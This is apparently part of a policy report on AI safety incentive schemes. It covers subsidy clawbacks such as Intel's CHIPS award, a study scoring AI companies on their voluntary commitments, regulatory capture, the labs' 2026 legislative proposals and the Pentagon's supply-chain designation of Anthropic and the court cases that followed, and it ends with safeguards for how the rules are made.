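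### How Intel's conditions changed

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build chip plants in the United States. Its conditions were unusually strict for an industrial subsidy.

| Condition | What the government could do |
|---|---|
| Build the plant on schedule | Withhold instalments and recover up to the whole award |
| Don't significantly expand chipmaking in China and certain other countries for ten years | Recover the whole award |
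| Don't share sensitive technology with certain foreign companies | Recover the whole award |
| Share unexpectedly high profits, if the award is above $150 million | Collect up to 75% of the award |

Staged payment worked as intended with the chipmaker Wolfspeed, which filed for bankruptcy in June 2025 before receiving any of a planned $750 million grant.

Intel was harder to discipline. It won an award of up to $7.86 billion in November 2024, then postponed its new plants in Ohio until 2030 or later. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion of the award, plus $3.2 billion from a related defence programme, in return for about 10% of the company. Intel no longer had to reach the remaining construction milestones to be paid. The deal also cancelled the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. It kept the limits on share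 buybacks and on expansion in certain countries.

The government got shares for money it had planned to give away, so the bargain wasn't bad financially. But it gave up much of its power to make Intel build on time, probably because no other American company could make the most advanced processors. As a large shareholder, it would also now lose money if it punished Intel. An AI agency should be wary of taking shares in a developer it has to discipline.

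Renegotiation doesn't always favour the company. In March 2025 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC raised its planned American investment from $65 billion to $165 billion without a larger grant, although the threat of tariffs may explain the increase better than the subsidy terms. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a chip plant takes years to replace, while a hospital can change its AI supplier in months if its software allows.

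### Promises with no penalty attached

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as safety testing and protecting their models from theft, with no penalty for breaking them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

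Companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The results section gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual companies' scores.)

A company with a low score hasn't necessarily broken a promise, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and some have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

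The study has no comparison group of companies that faced penalties, so it can't show that penalties would have raised the scores. It found that, more than a year after most of the promises, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had agreed to do. An agency can't punish a company for breaking a promise if nobody can tell whether it was kept, so a reward scheme should make developers publish evidence before they are paid.

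### Security rules in other industries

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared seven American programmes that make companies protect dangerous materials, infrastructure or sensitive data. The electricity industry first tried a voluntary programme to keep the grid reliable, but some companies didn't fully follow it. The industry's own standards body asked Congress for help, and a 2005 law gave the standards body the power to penalise companies that didn't comply.

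Penalties alone weren't enough, because companies that checked themselves often overlooked problems. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections, such as a second login step. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract. Officials found similar gaps when they began auditing health companies that had assessed themselves.

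Enforcement also depends on having enough staff. The number of investigators at the health department fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60, although complaints were rising and the department's privacy rules cover more than a million organisations. In another programme, the government approved cloud providers so slowly that some agencies used unapproved ones. Hospitals could do the same under an AI scheme that required them to buy from qualifying developers if the agency took a year to approve each one.

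Most of the programmes rarely used their harshest penalties. They usually gave a company a deadline to fix the problem and saved fines or expulsion for serious, repeated or deliberate violations. That would suit a developer with an outdated safety test, but it would be too lenient for one that hid the fact that an incumbent controlled it, which could wait until someone noticed and then correct the paperwork. Taking away a benefit worked only on companies that valued it, and some small firms gave up defence work because compliance cost too much.

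Mitch and colleagues couldn't establish which programme produced the best security, because little public data exists on how secure the companies were. Their evidence is mostly about whether companies followed the rules. An AI agency could avoid this problem by retesting a random sample of models each year, including those of developers that no longer take part.

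## Influence over how the rules are written and changed

Penalties can deter a company from breaking a scheme's rules, but not from getting them changed. Northgate, the cloud company in the earlier examples, did this legally by lending staff to the committee that drafted the safety tests. A new government can also change the rules, and could make them punish safe AI instead of rewarding it.

### When influence becomes capture

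In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation, because they can use it to raise prices or keep rivals out. They tend to get the rules they want because the benefits go to a few companies while the costs fall on everyone else. Suppose a loophole in the hospital scheme is worth $50 million a year to Northgate and costs 100 million patients 50 cents each. Northgate can justify spending millions on lobbyists to keep the loophole, but few patients would spend an afternoon opposing it to save 50 cents.

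Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added the problem of information in 1991. In their model, a regulated company knows its own costs, the legislature doesn't, and the agency between them sometimes finds out. If a developer claimed $50 million for a safety programme that really cost $30 million, and the government reimbursed the claim, an official who discovered the truth could save the public $20 million. The developer would therefore have a reason to keep that official quiet, perhaps with the prospect of a well-paid job. The government can reward officials for revealing what they find, or it can reduce what developers gain by exaggerating. Reimbursing only half of each claim would cut this developer's gain from $20 million to $10 million, but honest developers would probably do less safety work.

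AI has the features that make capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists them as rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. But a likely crime still needs evidence. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that people often allege capture without proving it. Under Carpenter's standard, an accuser has to:

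- explain what the public interest required
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry worked for the change, effectively enough to be a plausible cause

The fact that a rule benefits an industry is weak evidence by itself that the industry captured the rule-making. Laws that require child car seats, for example, increase the profits of the companies that make them and also save children's lives.

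### What interviews and public comments reveal

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and other policy experts, most of them American. They approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. These were the channels of influence that the experts raised most often:

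| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academia | 10 | Funding laboratories that can't afford their own computing |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained its model |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to a famous chief executive |
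| The media | 7 | Shaping coverage that officials then read |

Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. Most of the experts also thought industry had not yet captured American AI policy. Seventeen interviews can show which channels companies use, but not how often they succeed. The experts could also see only part of what went on in private.

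In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, including contentious readings of existing law and the argument that regulation stifles innovation. These are attempts at capture, and one of the researchers, Zeerak Talat, acknowledged that they could not draw a causal link between them and citizens' loss of influence, according to Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of big tobacco and big pharma*.

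Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the narrower idea that companies win by overwhelming agencies with technical material. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, then used language models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

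This is good evidence against one theory of capture, but it doesn't cover private meetings, where companies have a clear advantage. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Officials may also find a company's unpublished data on its model's failures more persuasive than many published papers.

### What the leading labs proposed in 2026

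In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before release and would override state laws on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, could recommend changes but not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects developers from an agency that stalls, but a staff shortage at CAISI would allow models to be released untested. OpenAI did ask Congress to fund CAISI properly, and it supported yearly outside audits and enforceable penalties.

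Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would let the government block a model only through a federal judge and only over a very large risk. It would also stop any other federal body from suspending a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, the same weak protection that California has adopted.

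The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted in the same post, called the bill reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, especially on rule-making and emergency shutdowns. He also gave a legitimate reason for this weakness, that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse those powers.

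Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the risk thresholds came from California law and that the bill would let a court halt a lab's internal use of a model as well as its release. His response appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He promised to clarify the role of the states and said the company was looking for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, criticized the bill from the other side, saying its lower threshold for a "frontier" model would hurt start-ups, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

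The third proposal, an industry standards body, needs no law. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies first wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). By late September they planned to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

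The AI body would set rules for reporting incidents, decide how labs should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. It is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. But the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. Without a similar supervisor, the AI body would answer mainly to the companies it was judging.

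### Attempts and results

Carpenter's standard separates what companies asked for from what they got.

| Event | Did policy move towards what companies wanted? | Did companies cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft | Not so far | Nothing yet to explain |
| California's cut in its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million | Yes, presumably | Possible, but a lower figure alone doesn't prove it |
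| A White House order creating an AI regulator, which stalled | Yes, for the companies that opposed it | Plausible |

If anything, Congress has moved away from the labs' proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it had three serious frontier AI bills before it by 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

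The stalled order is the best candidate for real influence, because the policy changed and the order's opponents are known. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese report relaying The Information's account, describes a draft order for a public-private regulator. Work on it stopped after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected. The White House then told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to agree on standards among themselves first. But the account rests on anonymous sources, and President Trump already disliked rules that might slow the industry, so the order could have stalled anyway.

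If those two companies stopped the order, they were opposing regulation altogether, which is the form of capture that most of Wei's experts feared. Stopping it also left the leading labs free to write the standards themselves. A company can benefit from a rule it never lobbied for, or from the outcome of a lobbying fight it lost.

AI companies and their executives have also spent money on elections, both for and against AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports regulation. Meta put $65 million into politics and then took back $25 million, according to a journalist whom thezvi quotes. The bills still grew stricter after the November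 elections, so a company's political spending is a poor measure of its influence.

### Would the labs' rules keep rivals out?

Critics suspect that the leading labs want safety rules partly because cheaper rivals are catching up. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the governance researcher Kristy Loke calls the timing of the labs' appeals for a slower pace "very suspicious". A Mozilla report in September had put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. In the same article, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel", though he and Loke think the labs' fears are at least partly genuine.

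OpenAI answers that its proposal covers only the most capable systems, and its blueprint warns against "locking today's industry structure into law". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a broader defence, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups with something to lose, such as lawyers, doctors and universities.

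Asking whether a small developer with an equally safe model could afford to meet the same rule is more useful than examining a company's motives, which are hard to test and can include both safety and advantage. The organisers of the labs' planned standards body don't expect to evaluate Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round, so the body seems harmless by this measure unless buyers are required to use its approvals. If a government told hospitals to buy only from developers the body had approved, the incumbents would control entry to a market that the hospital scheme had set aside for their competitors. A government can use the body's technical tests without that risk, as long as its own agency decides who qualifies.

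### Mistral and the EU's AI Act

Independent developers lobby too, sometimes for the same things as incumbents. In 2023 the French start-up Mistral lobbied against strict duties on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Its co-founder Cédric O had been France's minister for digital affairs and a known critic of the technology industry. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, two of whom independently mentioned his lobbying for a provision that would have exempted Mistral. France, Germany and Italy also pushed for lighter rules, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral.

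Negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act in December 2023. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company, and some members of the European Parliament concluded that Mistral, the European champion, had been acting as a front for a large American company.

The order of events doesn't prove that. Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules, because compliance costs are a heavier burden for a small company. The final Act also kept duties for general-purpose models, with concessions for open-source ones, so the lobbying only partly succeeded. But the investment was worth less than 1% of a company valued at about €2 billion, and none of the ownership tests described earlier would have caught it on the shares alone. An agency could ask every developer that comments on its rules to disclose any deal it has made or is negotiating with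 an incumbent. If Mistral's talks had already begun, officials could then have considered the partnership when judging its arguments.

### When the government changes the conditions

Governments can also distort a scheme. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed a standard contract clause for AI. The draft would bar a system from refusing a request because of its vendor's discretionary policies, and it would override any conflicting vendor terms. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, points out that vendors often program such refusals because they don't trust the model's answers. A vendor that removed them might then violate the clause's separate requirement for truthful output.

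Tillipman supports parts of the draft, such as the government's right to test what it buys and to switch suppliers. But she expects the fixed parts of the clause to burden small and mid-sized companies most, since large ones can absorb the cost or negotiate. The digital rights group EFF accepts that governments may use purchasing to pursue policy, but objects that this clause would make companies disable safeguards they consider necessary.

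The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had already shown how severely a buyer might respond when a developer refuses its terms. Anthropic would not drop two limits on its model, concerning lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Instead, in late February and early March 2026, the administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these measures and describes the government's supporting record as "slim".

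One argument for the government's position is that the military can't rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). A commander would reasonably worry that a model might refuse an instruction during an operation. That is a good reason for the military to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in work unrelated to the military.

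The courts have split:

- **27 August.** The California court struck down the designation under one procurement law. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
- **25 September.** The federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader law by two votes to one. It concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.
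- **13 October.** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports.

The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but the California court's injunction blocks the wider measures.

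### How a reward for safety can become a penalty

A purchasing preference combines a test with a reward for passing it, and a government can replace the test while keeping the reward. Suppose the hospital scheme requires models to refuse requests for dangerous drug doses, and a new minister changes the condition to "must not refuse any lawful request". The agency, the certificates and the duty to buy stay in place, but to keep qualifying, developers have to remove the safeguard that first qualified them.

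The developers that the scheme was meant to help would find the new condition hardest to refuse. If Pell, the small developer in the earlier examples, makes $80 million of its $100 million in sales through the scheme, refusing could cost it 80% of its revenue. An incumbent that makes 2% of its sales to the government would risk far less by refusing. Anthropic could go to court partly because it had many other customers.

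A government can already punish a supplier without a safety scheme, as the Pentagon did using a law meant for other purposes. A purchase mandate would extend that power from the government's own contracts to those of every hospital and bank the mandate covers. Capping the share of a developer's revenue that can come from the scheme would be safer, although a young company might struggle to find other customers at first.

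### Safeguards for the rule-making

**Writing the criteria into law** makes them harder to reverse. The Anthropic cases are close to a controlled comparison because both courts considered the same facts. The law at issue in the California case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covered "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Only the narrower wording protected the company. This is only one dispute, and the dissenting judge in Washington thought the broader law also required malice, so careful drafting doesn't guarantee a result.

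If Congress wrote today's safety tests into a statute, the tests would be obsolete long before it agreed on new ones. It would be better for the law to set the scheme's purpose, the independence rules and a ban on penalising safeguards, and for the agency to update the tests.

**Publishing reasons for every exemption** gives outsiders something to challenge. Biofuel producers can't check why a particular refinery escaped its quota, because the details are confidential, whereas the California judge could examine the Pentagon's reasons and find them weak. But agencies can learn to write explanations just to have them on record. In Love's study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Full explanations also take staff time and may expose trade secrets or security flaws. An AI agency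 could publish the applicant's name, the rule it waived and its main reason within a week, and give the sensitive details to an independent reviewer.

**Limits on moving between the agency and industry** address the problem that Laffont and Tirole described. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them. AI companies already recruit heavily from government. Anthropic had hired several former Biden administration staff by May 2025, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (2025). The companies behind the planned standards body have approached two former White House advisers about leading it, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A waiting period that covered only jobs at developers would not apply to jobs at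 the standards body.

Waiting periods also deter the specialists an agency most needs, since few people will take a government salary if they can't return to their field when they leave. The agency could pay them while they wait. If 20 specialists left each year and the agency paid each of them $200,000 for a year's wait, this would cost $4 million a year, which is small compared with the subsidies they had been awarding.

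**Paying public-interest groups to take part** would help offset industry's advantage in lobbyists. California has long made utilities reimburse groups that contribute substantially to its utility commission's decisions. For AI, the findings of Tran and colleagues suggest that such a fund may not be best spent on more written comments, because universities and civil society groups already cite more research than companies do. They probably need computing, access to models and people who can attend meetings. The drawback is that somebody has to choose who speaks for the public. An incumbent could set up a friendly group to collect the money, so applicants should disclose their donors.

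**Automatic expiry** forces a legislature to reconsider a scheme, but not necessarily with care. Congress created the US research credit in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. Each deadline gave the companies that claimed it another reason to lobby. Expiry can also damage the industry a scheme is meant to build. The US tax credit for wind power was due to end in December 2012, and Congress renewed it only at the last moment. Developers had already held back projects, and new installations fell by about 90% in 2013. An AI scheme could reduce both problems by requiring an independent evaluation to be published a year before expiry and letting developers keep benefits they had already earned.

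**Independent review** works only if the reviewer can overrule the agency. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court in the Anthropic case asked whether the Pentagon's judgement was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow required procedures before the exclusion as harmless. A scheme for hospital software would seldom raise national security issues, so the law creating it could require reviewers to assess the evidence afresh.

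Review also takes time. More than eight months after the designation, Anthropic still had no final answer. As with challenges from rivals, the agency could let a developer keep selling during the review, provided a review panel ruled within 60 days. That would occasionally leave an unsafe product on the market for up to two months, so the agency would also need the power to suspend sales at once if it had evidence of immediate danger to patients.
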